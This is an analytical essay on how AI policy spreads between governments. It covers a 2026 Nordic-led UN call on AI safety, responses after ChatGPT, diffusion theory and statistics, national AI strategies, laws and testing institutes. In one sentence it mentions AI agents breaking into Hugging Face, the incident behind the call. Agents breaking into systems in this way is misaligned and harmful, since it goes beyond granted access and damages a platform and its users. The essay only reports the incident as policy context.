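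The Call remained open to others. A week later, the Norwegian broadcaster NRK gave the total as 23 in an article's summary and 22 in its text, so the higher figure may reflect one new signature or an error. Stanciuc noted that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed as of September 22. But Macron pressed for stronger controls at the UN, and Burnham wanted Britain to broker an agreement of its own, so the shock had reached more governments than the list of signatories shows.

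About 10% of the UN's 193 members signed, and they were far from a random sample:

| Group | Signed at launch | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nordic countries | 4 of 5 | 80% |
| NATO members | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| EU members | 8 of 27 | 30% |
| Countries in the G20 | 5 of 19 | 26% |
| African countries | 2 of 54 | 4% |
| Latin American and Caribbean countries | 0 of 33 | 0% |

Sweden, which had a general election on September 13, was the only Nordic country that did not sign. Region and alliance clearly mattered, although Kazakhstan, a treaty ally of Russia, also signed. The G20 figure shows that the signatories were not all small states.

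The lack of a frontier AI industry is harder to test. No signatory is home to a company that competes with the leading American and Chinese laboratories, but the absence of the United States and China is weak evidence on its own, because 20 UN members chosen at random would have an 80% chance of including neither. Trump's open rejection of global controls is much stronger evidence about the United States, while China was not opposed to oversight within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

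Still, a plausible reason for the pattern is that these governments gave up little by signing. In Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen (2026), *Støre med internasjonalt KI-initiativ*, Norway's digitalisation minister, Torgeir Micaelsen, observes that a few companies in a few countries lead the research. The burden of mandatory testing would fall mostly on firms that the signatories neither host nor tax.

Which countries sign also depends on who invites them. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* lists 27 countries and the European Union as signatories to a ministerial statement at the May 2024 AI summit in Seoul. Only nine of those 27 were among the 20 countries that signed the Nordic-led Call at launch. Britain and South Korea hosted the Seoul summit, whereas Støre and Stubb started with leaders they could telephone. With a different organizer in September 2026, the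 same shock might have led to quite a different list of signatories.

The leading powers have not moved as a bloc on such statements:

| Statement | United States | China | Britain | France |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | signed | signed | signed | signed |
| Seoul ministerial, May 2024 | signed | did not | signed | signed |
| Paris summit, February 2025 | did not | signed | did not | signed |
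| The Call at launch, September 2026 | did not | did not | did not | did not |

The correlation between the American and Chinese columns is zero, because each of the four possible combinations occurs once, while the correlation between the American and British columns is 1. Four statements are far too few for a serious estimate, and governments signed others in these years, any of which could change the figures. Still, the table does not support the idea that a common shock makes the United States and China as likely to sign the same document as the United States and Britain.

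### The wave after ChatGPT

OpenAI had already set off one wave of government activity when it released the chatbot ChatGPT on November 30, 2022. The release involved no accident, but people could try the system themselves, and AI researchers warned of possible harm. In March 2023 an open letter called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI to the risks from pandemics and nuclear war. As in 2026, insiders raised the alarm some months after the event, and governments issued their joint statement after that.

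These were the main measures that followed, within about a year:

| Measure | Date | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| China's interim rules on generative AI services | August 2023 | In force |
| American executive order on AI | October 2023 | Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| G7 code of conduct for AI developers | October 2023 | Still voluntary |
| Bletchley Declaration | November 2023 | Led to further summits |
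| Britain's AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Now the AI Security Institute |
| American AI Safety Institute | November 2023 | Renamed in 2025, without "safety" in the title |
| EU rules on general-purpose AI | Agreed in December 2023 | In force since August 2025 |

Three of these governments responded seriously. The American order required companies to report safety tests on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The EU's negotiators agreed on duties for models with systemic risk, and Britain paid for a testing institute. China's rules were binding too, but they dealt largely with what chatbots may tell the public, so it is less clear that they were based on the premise that AI is exceptional. If each government had only a small and independent chance of responding in a given year, three serious responses within six weeks in late 2023 would be very unlikely.

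The European Commission had already proposed its AI Act in 2021, and China had rules on synthetic media in force by January 2023. This fits Kingdon's point about ready-made proposals. After a shock, a government can pass a bill that has already been proposed much faster than it can produce a new one, and which governments have a bill ready is partly luck.

Downs was largely right about what would last. The EU law, the British institute and, under another name, the American institute all survived the loss of interest. The American order, which rested on one president's signature, lasted less than 15 months. Three years after Bletchley, the number of major governments still taking serious measures depended more on the legal form of the original response than on how alarmed anyone had been.

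The organizers of the Bletchley summit tried to sustain attention by scheduling further summits in advance. SiliconANGLE (2023) reported that South Korea would hold a second summit within six months and France another about a year after the first. Leaders at the Seoul summit agreed on a network of national safety institutes to share information about models and incidents, according to the UK government. The subject had changed by the Paris summit in February 2025. Around 60 countries signed a declaration there in favour of AI that is open, inclusive and trustworthy, but the United States and Britain did not, as MIA's *US and UK opt out of international call for regulated AI use* (2025) reported. Regular meetings gave governments a place to act together, but could not create the alarm that would push them to do so.

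Even so, the earlier wave may have strengthened the later one. The advisory body on AI that Guterres set up in October 2023 recommended a scientific panel, which the General Assembly created in 2025. That panel was in place when the agents broke into Hugging Face. A government that missed the first reports now had an official UN document the week its leader was in New York.

### Does it take a crisis?

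Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (March 2026) argued that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the consequences of inaction are too serious to ignore. The contrast between the UN weeks of 2025 and 2026 lends this some support, as does the response to the Chernobyl disaster. The reactor exploded on April 26, 1986, and five months later states adopted two conventions, one on giving early notice of nuclear accidents and one on helping the victims.

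But those conventions required little of governments. After Chernobyl, states quickly agreed to share information, but more intrusive measures took longer. A general treaty on the safety of nuclear power stations, which affected how states ran their own industries, followed only in 1994. The Call requests both incident reports and an international institution, and the reports will probably be easier to obtain for much the same reason.

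There is also evidence against the claim that only a crisis will bring rapid progress. The governments that acted in 2023 had seen an impressive product and some frightening letters, but nothing that most people would call a crisis. The General Assembly created its panel in a year when official interest in AI safety was low. But these are national measures or advisory bodies, and Chatham House was writing about rapid progress at the global level, of which there has been very little with or without a crisis. With so few cases, the claim is hard to refute, because if a frightening event leads to no treaty, the claim's defenders can say that the event was not bad enough.

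The summer's breach frightened people, but the global response committed governments to little. Malcolm Langford, a law professor at the University of Oslo, told NRK that the Call contained no treaty, no obligation and no possibility of sanctions, and called it a promise to want to make rules. In the same article, Eriksen (2026), *Hard kritikk mot Støres KI-opprop*, the AI researcher Morten Goodwin points out that Støre's signature doesn't control what an American company develops. When NRK asked Micaelsen what a call changes, the minister conceded that it was a fair question and said Norway had little choice but to use every diplomatic means it had.

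Suppose a government has a 10% chance of responding seriously within a few years. Suppose also that, if invited, 90% of the governments that will respond seriously would sign a statement like the Call, as would 60% of those that won't. A signature then raises the estimate from 10% to only about 14%. A refusal is stronger evidence, lowering the estimate to under 3%, but only if the government was actually invited and declined. The 60% is a guess, and the lower it is, the stronger the evidence from a signature.

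Signatories' later actions are more informative. By October 12, Norway's government was working on a new AI safety strategy (Urke, 2026, *Norge vil bidra til KI-kontroll*). A further statement followed in November, the *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (Prime Minister of Canada, 2026). AI companies also signed it, and a French safety group criticized it as toothless (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*). Attention had therefore lasted at least seven weeks after the Call. In the earlier wave, the first binding measure in the table came more than eight months after the release of ChatGPT, and the EU agreed on its rules after a year. At the same pace, binding measures prompted by the break-in at Hugging Face would arrive between the spring and summer of 2027.

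## How policies spread from one government to another

Some governments respond partly because another government already has, as Carney did after Støre's text message. Political scientists call the general process policy diffusion, meaning that one government's adoption of a policy changes the chance that another adopts it. *Transnational diffusion* treats diffusion as a process, not an outcome. The process can leave countries' policies less alike, for example when a government rejects a policy after seeing it fail in a neighboring country.

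### Four mechanisms

Researchers usually distinguish learning, competition and emulation, as Gilardi and Wasserfallen (2017) do in *Policy Diffusion*, and many add coercion.

Policies spread through learning when governments watch the results of a policy tried elsewhere and revise their view of whether it would work at home. The results can be practical, such as a fall in traffic deaths after a helmet law, or political, such as election defeats after restrictions on abortion (McCann 2014, *Innovation Choices and Diffusion Patterns*). If governments learn this way, the data should show them copying successful policies and dropping failed ones. Japan's economic policies were a model for much of Asia in the 1970s and 1980s, but became far less attractive once its growth stalled in the 1990s.

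Governments can't learn from a policy that nobody has tried, but Strumpf (2002), in *Does Government Decentralization Increase Policy Innovation?*, points out that each has a reason to let another go first, because a successful experiment also benefits its imitators. Learning is also weak for policies meant to prevent rare disasters, including many proposed rules for AI, because a year without a disaster looks much the same whether or not the policy worked. Still, Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, finds that countries' actions on climate change are positively correlated over time, even though each could leave the effort to others. Melnick's explanation is that other countries learn from one country's measures how well a green transition works and what it is worth economically.

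Competition changes how much a government gains from a policy. If one country lets investors withdraw their money freely, capital flows there, and a rival that keeps its controls is worse off than before, even if it has learned nothing new. In *The Globalization of Liberalization*, Simmons and Elkins (2004) predict that countries competing for the same capital will converge on the same policy, which may be open or restrictive. This matching should appear between rivals however far apart they are, but not where firms and money can't move or where a country has no close substitute.

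A government emulates when it adopts a policy to look like governments it respects, whether or not it has evidence that the policy works. McCann cites a finding that small cities copy the policies of the nearest bigger city. Policies copied for this reason should closely resemble the original, spread from prestigious governments or between culturally similar ones, and keep spreading after poor results. Emulation weakens when the respected governments disagree with one another. It may also be superficial, since creating an office with no powers can be enough to make a government look modern.

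Coercion spreads a policy when a powerful state or lender threatens other countries or makes a loan or trade deal conditional on a change of policy, as the United States reportedly did when it pressed Chile and Singapore to open further to foreign capital during free trade talks. If a policy spreads this way, the countries that depend most on the powerful one should change their policies first, and some should change back when the pressure ends. Coercion fails against a state strong enough to refuse, so it is a poor way for the United States and China to change each other's AI policies.

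### How researchers measure diffusion

Most of the evidence comes from event-history models, which estimate how long governments wait before adopting a policy and what shortens the wait. Their central quantity is the hazard, roughly the chance that a government which hasn't yet adopted will do so in the next day or year. A common version, the Cox model, is

h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline hazard, which depends only on elapsed time. Each x is a factor that may speed up or slow down adoption, such as a country's wealth or the number of its neighbours that have already adopted, and each β measures how much that factor matters. Researchers usually report exp(β), the hazard ratio, which multiplies the hazard when x rises by one. A ratio of 1 means no effect. If a government has a 2% chance of adopting each month when none of its neighbours have adopted, and the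 hazard ratio is 1.5 per adopting neighbour, then three adopting neighbours raise the monthly chance to 2% × 1.5³, or about 6.8%.

Some governments still haven't adopted the policy when the study ends. They are "right-censored", meaning the researcher knows only that they waited longer than the study lasted. The model still includes them because a long wait is informative.

To test a particular channel of influence, researchers calculate a spatial lag, which is the average policy of other countries weighted by how close each is to the country in question. Closeness can be geographic, or it can be based on trade, competition for investment, or a shared main religion. Researchers can then compare which measure best predicts adoption. If four of a country's ten rivals for investment have adopted a policy, and all ten are weighted equally, its spatial lag for competition is 0.4.

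### The opening of economies, 1967–1996

Simmons and Elkins used these methods to study why governments opened their economies to foreign money and goods. Their working paper covers up to 182 members of the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and three policies: free payment for foreign goods, services and debts (the current account), free movement of investment funds (the capital account), and a single exchange rate instead of several for different purposes. Between 1967 and 1996, the share of members with an open capital account rose from 24% to 30%, and the share with a single exchange rate rose from 73% to 88%.

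The changes came in bursts, with many in the mid-1990s. That alone doesn't show that governments influenced one another, since shared conditions can also produce bursts. Simmons and Elkins therefore compared several channels of diffusion with one another and with explanations that don't involve diffusion, such as currency crises, world interest rates and domestic politics. They estimated six models, with separate ones for opening up and closing down.

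Competition for capital had the strongest effect. Simmons and Elkins counted two countries as rivals if Standard & Poor's gave their government bonds the same risk rating. When the share of a country's rivals with a liberal policy rose by ten percentage points, the country became 1.8 times as likely to open its capital account and 2.1 times as likely to unify its exchange rate. These ratios multiply with each further ten-point rise, so going from no liberal rivals to half would raise the hazard of opening the capital account about nineteenfold (1.8⁵). The model predicts that by the mid-1980s, almost 30% of countries with half their rivals liberalized would have opened their capital accounts, compared with less than 5% of countries with no liberal rivals.

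In all six models, countries also followed others with the same main religion. Simmons and Elkins interpret this as learning, since a government unsure what a policy will do may look for examples in societies like its own, but it could also be emulation. In four of the six models, governments followed the fastest-growing tenth of economies, which fits learning from success.

Several plausible channels made little difference. Telephone traffic between countries had no general effect, and the results for business contacts were inconsistent. Borrowing from the IMF never made liberalization more likely, which is evidence against coercion through IMF lending. Distance and shared borders explained nothing further once the model included rivalry and culture. Currency crises tended to precede some kinds of liberalization, but shared economic shocks explained less overall than the policies of rivals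 and cultural peers.

### The spread of COVID-19 restrictions

In March 2020, about 80% of the members of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich democracies, adopted the same four restrictions within two weeks. Their populations, hospitals and numbers of infections differed widely. *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries* (Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues, 2020) examines whether each government was responding to its own epidemic or to what other governments were doing.

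They followed 36 countries from January 15 to March 30, 2020, and recorded 138 nationwide adoptions of five measures, including school closures and limits on movement within the country. Each country entered the model when it reported its first case. These are the main results when the model included all the factors together:

| Factor (increase of one unit) | Hazard ratio | Effect on adoption |
|---|---|---|
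| Earlier adoptions of the measure in the same region | 1.32 | Faster |
| Population density (logarithm) | 2.01 | Faster |
| Hospital beds per 1,000 people | 0.70 | Slower |
| Income inequality (Gini index, 0–100) | 0.81 | Slower |
| Electoral democracy (0–100) | 0.94 | Slower |
| Deaths per 100,000 people | 0.10 | Very uncertain |
| Share of people aged 65 or over | 0.94 | No clear effect |
| Income per head (logarithm) | 0.58 | No clear effect |

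Each earlier adoption in the region raised a country's chance of adopting a policy at any given time by about a third, so three earlier adoptions more than doubled it. Countries with more deaths or more old people were no quicker to act, even though the virus was most dangerous to the old. Stronger democracies were slower to act but responded more to their neighbours' decisions.

Sebhatu and colleagues conclude that governments were largely following one another, partly because a leader who acts along with others is less likely to be accused of acting too late. Doing the same as everyone else gives leaders more protection when less is known about what works, which is a good reason to expect correlation under uncertainty.

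This result may partly reflect rising fear rather than influence between neighbours. The model measures time from each country's first case, but alarm grew everywhere by calendar date, so in mid-March the number of adopting neighbours and the general level of fear were rising together. Sebhatu and colleagues added an indicator for the period after March 11, when the World Health Organization declared a pandemic, and the main results held. But they left it out of the main analysis because it overlapped so much with earlier adoptions. Adoptions in the same region predicted more than adoptions across the whole OECD, which supports influence between neighbours, although frightening news also travels more easily within a region.

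In *Decision-Making in the Dark* (2025), Curini, Daniele and Stanig used daily data on OECD countries up to March 2022 to test the expectation that governments would copy one another when lifting COVID restrictions as well as when imposing them. According to PoliSciData's *Countries Imitated COVID Tightening—But Not Reopenings*, governments copied one another only when tightening. A correlation estimated from the tightening of March 2020 would therefore have been a poor guide to the reopenings.

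### Galton's problem

Both studies face Galton's problem, the difficulty of telling whether similar cases arose independently, from a shared cause or by copying. The Victorian statistician Francis Galton raised it in 1888, after the anthropologist Edward Tylor had compared marriage customs across hundreds of peoples. Galton asked how many of them were independent cases, since some might have copied a custom from the same source. Tylor risked counting copies as independent cases, whereas researchers who study policy diffusion more often risk seeing copying where governments acted alone.

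Volden, Ting and Carpenter (2008), in *A Formal Model of Learning and Policy Diffusion*, show that governments acting independently can appear to be learning from one another. In their model, governments choose among policies whose benefits they don't yet know. In one version each government learns only from its own experience, and in the other they also learn from one another. Both versions produce much of what scholars had accepted as evidence of diffusion. Even when governments don't learn from one another, some adopt a policy before others because domestic pressure is stronger in some places, and similar governments adopt at similar times because they face similar problems. McCann adds that over a longer period, adoptions by independent governments can also follow the S-shaped curve often associated with diffusion (a slow start, a rush and a levelling off) if events make the policy more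 attractive to all of them at once.

Adam (2016), in *Simulating policy diffusion through learning*, tested whether standard statistical methods would lead researchers to this mistake. The simulation placed 49 imaginary states on a seven-by-seven grid and gave each a choice between two policies, one twice as effective as the other, over ten rounds. When states could observe exactly how effective a policy was, a regression on their neighbours' choices correctly distinguished states that learned from neighbours from states that learned alone. When their observations were slightly inaccurate, the regression showed highly significant influence whether or not states had looked at one another. Adam concludes that clusters are almost inevitable when some 80% of states adopt a policy within a short time. About the same share adopted the COVID-19 restrictions.

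Shalizi and Thomas (2010) make a more fundamental objection in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*. Homophily is the tendency of similar individuals to form ties. They imagine two friends, Ian and Joey, who both jump off a bridge. Ian may have followed Joey, they may be friends because both love thrills, or the bridge may be collapsing.

The same difficulty arises with governments. Suppose two governments are allies because both are unusually cautious about new technology, and no researcher has measured this caution. The first government's past policy is evidence of how cautious it is and, because the two are allies, of how cautious the second is. The second government's caution affects its later policy, so the first's policy predicts the second's even if neither has influenced the other. More data of the same kind won't isolate the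 influence. To do that, a researcher must measure the traits that shape either the ties or the policies, or make strong assumptions about them.

Researchers had hoped to avoid this problem by looking at one-sided ties. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian. Shalizi and Thomas simulated 400 people who had no influence on one another, and ran the simulation 5,000 times. In about 77% of the runs, the estimated influence was still stronger from the person named to the person who named them, as it would be if the influence were real. Chance alone would produce that result in half the runs. The same doubt would apply to a study of small states that watch the United States while the United States ignores them.

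Studies based on borders partly avoid the problem of homophily, because countries don't choose their neighbours for their similarity. But neighbours share climates, markets and, in 2020, outbreaks, which creates the problem that *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) calls environmental confounding.

### Tests that do better

Gilardi (2010) calls the verdict of Volden and colleagues perhaps "excessively gloomy", arguing that researchers have shown that policies diffuse but have been less successful at showing why. Gilardi's study of cuts to unemployment benefits looked at whether governments responded to the results of other countries' reforms. According to McCann, left-wing governments copied cuts only from countries where unemployment had improved, whereas right-wing governments copied them regardless. If governments had merely been reacting to the same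 conditions, they would have had no obvious reason to divide in this way.

McCann lists further signs that governments are learning from each other, as suggested by the model of Volden and colleagues. A policy's success abroad should matter most to ideologically moderate governments, because the others have largely made up their minds. Governments that abandon a policy should do so in groups of similar countries, not just at the same time.

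Adam proposes looking for governments that reverse their own decisions while the same party stays in power. In the simulation with inaccurate observations, states that learned alone changed policy twice in only 4 of 4,900 cases. States that learned from neighbours changed twice about 32% of the time and three times about 31% of the time, because each new experiment by a neighbour gave them another reason to switch. The simulation probably exaggerates this difference, since Adam gave neighbours' experience extra weight to ensure diffusion, and few real governments change policy three times in ten decisions.

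Another approach is to add a comparison with someone who could not have had any influence. Shalizi and Thomas describe a study by Elwert and Christakis that compared each subject with a friend and with a third person, who was as similar to the subject as the friend was but could not influence the subject. Any correlation with the third person must come from similarity, and any additional correlation with the friend is probably due to influence. For governments, the comparison could be with a similar country whose decision was still secret when the government being studied made its own.

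Simmons and Elkins used a weaker version of the same idea when they compared channels. If hidden similarity explained everything, it would have to produce strong correlations between countries with the same bond rating and none between countries that often telephone each other. They concede that this is possible, because countries with similar ratings resemble each other in many ways. They therefore repeated the test with a second measure of rivalry, based on education and infrastructure. The effects were in the same direction in all six models but were statistically significant only for opening the capital account, so competition is a likely explanation for that policy and a weaker one for the others.

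Shalizi and Thomas also suggest a test that ignores ties. A researcher randomly splits the network in half, checks whether one half's past predicts the other's future, and averages the result over many splits. They admit that the test may have very little power to detect influence, even in a large network. It would be useless for the handful of governments that matter most for AI. With so few cases, direct evidence of who persuaded whom, such as the text messages behind the Nordic-led Call, is probably more informative than any regression.

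### When one adoption triggers the rest

When governments influence one another, small differences between them can greatly change how many eventually adopt a policy. In 1978 the sociologist Mark Granovetter described a model in which each person joins a collective action once the number of others who have joined reaches that person's threshold. Simmons and Elkins apply the same idea to governments.

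Suppose ten governments, A to J, are considering a costly policy on AI:

| Government | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| After one change | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |

With the original thresholds, A acts first. B needs one other government to have acted, so it follows. C needs two, so it acts next, and so on until all ten have acted. If B's threshold rises from 1 to 2, A still acts, but B and C both need two others to have acted and only one has, so nobody follows. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6, but the number of adopters falls from ten to one.

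In the second outcome, nine of the ten governments don't act only because each is waiting for others to go first, though an observer who saw only this outcome could conclude that they didn't care about AI. If any one of the nine acted for reasons of its own, all the others would follow. Even J, the most reluctant, could set this off. If J acts, there are two adopters, which is enough for B and C to act. The resulting four are enough for D and E, and the cascade continues until all ten have acted. Full adoption would also be stable in this case, because each government would see nine others acting and no threshold is higher than nine.

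A single unknown threshold can therefore create a very strong correlation. Suppose an observer knows every threshold except B's, and thinks it has a 10% chance of being 1 and a 90% chance of being 2. A will certainly act. Each of the other nine has a 10% chance of acting. Either all of them act or none do, so the chance that all nine act is also 10%. If their decisions were independent, that chance would be one in a billion.

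Real governments probably don't count every adopter equally. Simmons and Elkins tested whether the worldwide share of countries with a liberal policy made others liberalize, as a simple threshold model implies, and found almost no effect. The governments they studied responded to particular rivals and cultural peers. This could keep a cascade from spreading beyond one group. Suppose the ten governments have their original thresholds but form two camps, A to E and F to J, and each government watches only its own camp. The first camp's thresholds run from 0 to 4, so all five of its governments will act. No government in the second camp will act, because each needs at least five others to act first and has only four to watch.

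## How national AI strategies and rules have spread

In 2017, Canada published what scholars widely regard as the first national AI strategy. China and Finland followed the same year, and by the end of 2025 almost half the world's states had one. Some governments have also passed AI laws, opened institutes to test advanced models, or barred officials from using a Chinese chatbot. Some of these measures take far more money and effort than others, so comparing them gives a rough test of whether less demanding measures spread more readily.

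### Ninety-five strategies

Faveri and Bhasin (2026), in *Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies*, looked for national AI strategies in 205 UN member and non-member states. They counted a document only if it dealt solely with AI and covered the whole country, which excluded plans for a single ministry or industry and digital strategies with a chapter on AI. By the end of 2025 they had found 95 published strategies, another 30 in progress and five that governments had called for. They also give totals for the end of 2020 and of 2022, but these may use slightly different definitions.

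| Period | New strategies | Total at end of period | Yearly chance that a state without a strategy published one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2020 | 49 | 49 | 6.6% |
| 2021–2022 | 19 | 68 | 6.3% |
| 2023–2025 | 27 | 95 | 7.1% |

The average hazard for each period, shown in the last column, hardly changes. Faveri and Bhasin's totals show publication slowing slightly, from about 12 new strategies a year to about 9, although they describe it as speeding up, particularly after 2020. The release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 had little visible effect. If each new strategy had made every other government more likely to write one, the hazard should have climbed as the total rose from 0 to 95.

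Governments may still have influenced one another even though the hazard was steady. The keenest governments publish first, so those still without a strategy are increasingly reluctant or short of staff, which by itself would lower the hazard. Something offset this, perhaps the example of other countries or just the growing importance of AI. The later adopters were also different from the earlier ones. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey from Stanford University, emerging economies produced more than half of the new strategies in 2024.

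The number of new strategies also surged in 2019, which the averages do not show. Of the strategies that Faveri and Bhasin read closely, 18 date from that year, compared with five from 2018 and nine from 2020. In December 2018 the European Commission presented a plan that required every member state to have its own AI strategy by the middle of 2019 (Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler, 2026, *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*). The member states missed the target, but many started drafting, which helped cause the surge. This was mild coercion, since the instruction came from above. The European strategies of 2019 are therefore not separate evidence of concern about AI, because a single Commission decision prompted many of them.

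### What the strategies contain

Faveri and Bhasin coded 74 national AI strategies that were publicly available in English, including updated versions. They read all the strategies to draw up a list of goals, means and principles, then reread each one to record which items it contained. For each decision, they copied out the supporting passage.

| Item | Strategies containing it (of 74) |
|---|---|
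| Support for national AI research | 71 |
| Ethical use of AI | 68 |
| Building national capacity | 61 |
| Becoming a leader in AI | 59 |
| Human rights as a goal | 23 |
| National security as a goal | 15 |

Fewer than 30 strategies focused on legislation and regulation, and fewer than 30 encouraged public consultation. Governments agreed on politically easy measures but differed on those that would constrain them or their companies.

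Faveri and Bhasin describe the agreement on research and ethics as convergence, which they define as movement from different starting points towards a common position. The strategies are clearly similar, but there is less evidence that they became more similar over time. All but three of the 74 support research, so governments must have agreed on it almost from the start. The trends are also hard to interpret because Faveri and Bhasin plotted the number of strategies containing each item rather than the share, so any item looks popular in a year when many strategies were published, such as 2019.

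They leave the causes of the similarity largely open. The 59 strategies that aim at leadership suggest that competition is one, as does the language of the European documents. Bucher and colleagues analysed 22 of these documents and observed three drafting committees over six months. They found that the texts create urgency by combining fear of falling behind with hope of leadership. But most of these countries have no realistic prospect of leading the world in AI, and governments can copy competitive language without competing.

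*Inspiration for AI Diplomacy* (2026), by the Dutch research institute Clingendael, is more direct evidence that governments study one another. It reviewed the policies of Britain, Denmark, France and Singapore to help the Netherlands write a strategy for AI diplomacy. Clingendael chose these four for their strong policies or their leadership in particular fields. It is hard to say whether this is learning or emulation, because a strong policy on paper may not have produced good results.

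In Africa, national AI strategies closely resemble the African Union's. Faveri and Bhasin suggest that governments with few AI specialists of their own used the regional text as a template. This is uncertain because the African Union published its strategy in August 2024, and those of Nigeria and Zambia date from the same year. The national strategies could have influenced the African Union's instead, or the drafters of both could have drawn on the same outside advice.

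Such comparisons also depend on which document a researcher picks. Spill's *How countries write their AI futures* sorts countries into four types based on the text of their policies. It places the United States in the growth-oriented group based on the 2025 Action Plan, but the country's legislative recommendations of March 2026 would put it in a different group.

### How many address AI that is hard to control?

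No one appears to have counted how many of the 95 strategies address very capable or hard-to-control AI. Faveri and Bhasin had no category for it, though they suggest future researchers add one for safety frameworks. Existing counts are much smaller.

*AI Policies towards the AGI Challenge* (Koundouri, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2025) examined official AI documents from the European Union and 11 countries, including the United States, China, Britain, India and Russia, and found that none addressed AGI. This probably understates governments' interest, because a document can deal with the subject without using the term. The EU's AI Act, for example, was in the sample and has special duties for models that pose systemic risk. An online forum post, *Why do governments refer to existential risks primarily in…*, described Britain's National AI Strategy of 2021 as the first case its writer had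 seen of a government treating the control problem (how people can keep control of highly capable AI) as a matter of global security.

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) covers the AI strategies of 13 African countries. All 13 heavily emphasised economic development, while six paid little attention to safety. Discussion of safety was mostly about disinformation, privacy, biased algorithms and lost jobs, with little about the risks of increasingly capable frontier systems. Iluobe and Selvan also compared the strategies with what leaders said in public. They rated Ethiopia's strategy medium to high on safety but its leaders' speeches low, and they quote its prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as saying, "Our slumber worries me more than AI."

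Stanford HAI warns that a list of published strategies shows what governments intend to do, not how much progress they have made. Most of these strategies aim at growth, so a new one is weak evidence that a government is responding seriously to advanced AI.

### Laws modelled on the EU's, or set against it

Binding rules are a better guide. Most of the dates below come from *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026), which compared AI policy in seven countries and the European Union as of August 2026.

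| Government | Measure | Dates |
|---|---|---|
| China | Separate rules on synthetic media, generative AI and labelling | 2022, 2023 and September 2025 |
| European Union | AI Act | In force August 2024, with duties phased in from February 2025 |
| South Korea | AI Basic Act | Enacted January 2025, in effect January 2026 |
| Japan | AI Promotion Act | Promulgated June 2025, fully in effect September 2025 |
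| Italy | National AI law | September 2025 |
| India | Voluntary governance guidelines | November 2025 |

Many observers expected other countries to copy the EU's AI rules, as they had copied its privacy law, a pattern known as the Brussels effect. Companies that already have to meet strict European rules have less reason to oppose similar ones at home, and other governments can adapt a law that is already written.

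The spread of AI rules is easiest to see where countries had the least choice. Italy was the first EU member state to pass its own AI law, and wrote it to fit the EU's AI Act, which already applied there. Norway is not an EU member but follows much of EU law, and planned to implement the Act by 2026. Both countries were acting under legal obligations, so neither is an independent example of a government deciding to regulate AI.

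South Korea was free to write its own rules. Like the EU, it passed a general AI law that sets stricter duties for systems used in important decisions and requires some foreign providers to appoint a local representative. It enacted the law in January 2025, before the first duties under the EU's AI Act applied in February, so it can't have been learning from the Act's results. It was either emulating the EU or preparing for rules that Korean exporters would face anyway. But the law defines its most powerful class of systems partly by a training threshold of 10²⁶ operations, the figure in the American executive order of 2023, whereas the AI Act uses 10²⁵. South Korea may have arrived at such a round number independently, but it probably borrowed from both the EU and the United States.

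Japan's law responded to the same debate but reached the opposite conclusion. In February 2025 a government report warned that too much regulation could hold back the benefits of AI, and the government said it wanted Japan to be the "most AI-friendly country in the world", as Koundouri and colleagues note. Under the resulting law, the government can request information, issue guidance and publicly disclose that a company has not complied, but it cannot fine anyone. These stated aims suggest that competition influenced the law. Strict rules elsewhere gave Japan a chance to attract developers by being more lenient, so the spread of AI regulation made the two laws less alike. Competition also led the EU to delay its rules on high-risk systems, a change made law by Regulation 2026/1744.

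Elsewhere, the European approach has influenced drafts more than laws. Koundouri and colleagues found India working on risk tiers inspired by the EU and the OECD, but the guidelines India issued six months later were voluntary and deliberately light. Canada also prepared an AI bill, then withdrew it. Governments can easily copy foreign rules into a draft, but domestic companies have the strongest reason to object when those rules are about to bind them. China had rules on synthetic media before the AI Act existed and still had no general AI law by August 2026, so there is little sign that it was following the EU.

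Counting laws gives a distorted picture of how AI rules have spread. According to Stanford HAI, G20 countries had no AI laws in 2016. By the end of 2025, the United States had passed 25, South Korea 17 and China one. Yet China regulates chatbots in detail, mostly through measures that its regulators issue without a new statute. The American total includes the Take It Down Act, which deals with intimate images shared without consent and has nothing to do with how powerful AI may become.

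### Safety institutes and their changing names

Testing institutes spread faster than general AI laws, reaching six countries in about a year. Britain and the United States announced theirs within days of each other in November 2023, around the Bletchley summit. Japan followed in February 2024, Singapore in May, and Canada and South Korea in November. The evidence for emulation is good in this case, because the institutes had nearly the same name and purpose and their governments met regularly. The network that leaders agreed on in Seoul gave other countries a further reason to create an institute, since they needed a body of this kind to take part. Institutes were also inexpensive to set up, because a government could place one inside an existing agency, as the United States did.

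The institutes' names then began to diverge. In February 2025, the month Britain declined to sign the Paris declaration, it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and focused the institute's public mandate on serious security risks. The United States renamed its institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. Britain moved first, so it wasn't copying the American name change, though it may have been adapting to the new administration in Washington. South Korea's institute kept its name, but the network eventually dropped "safety" as well and is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

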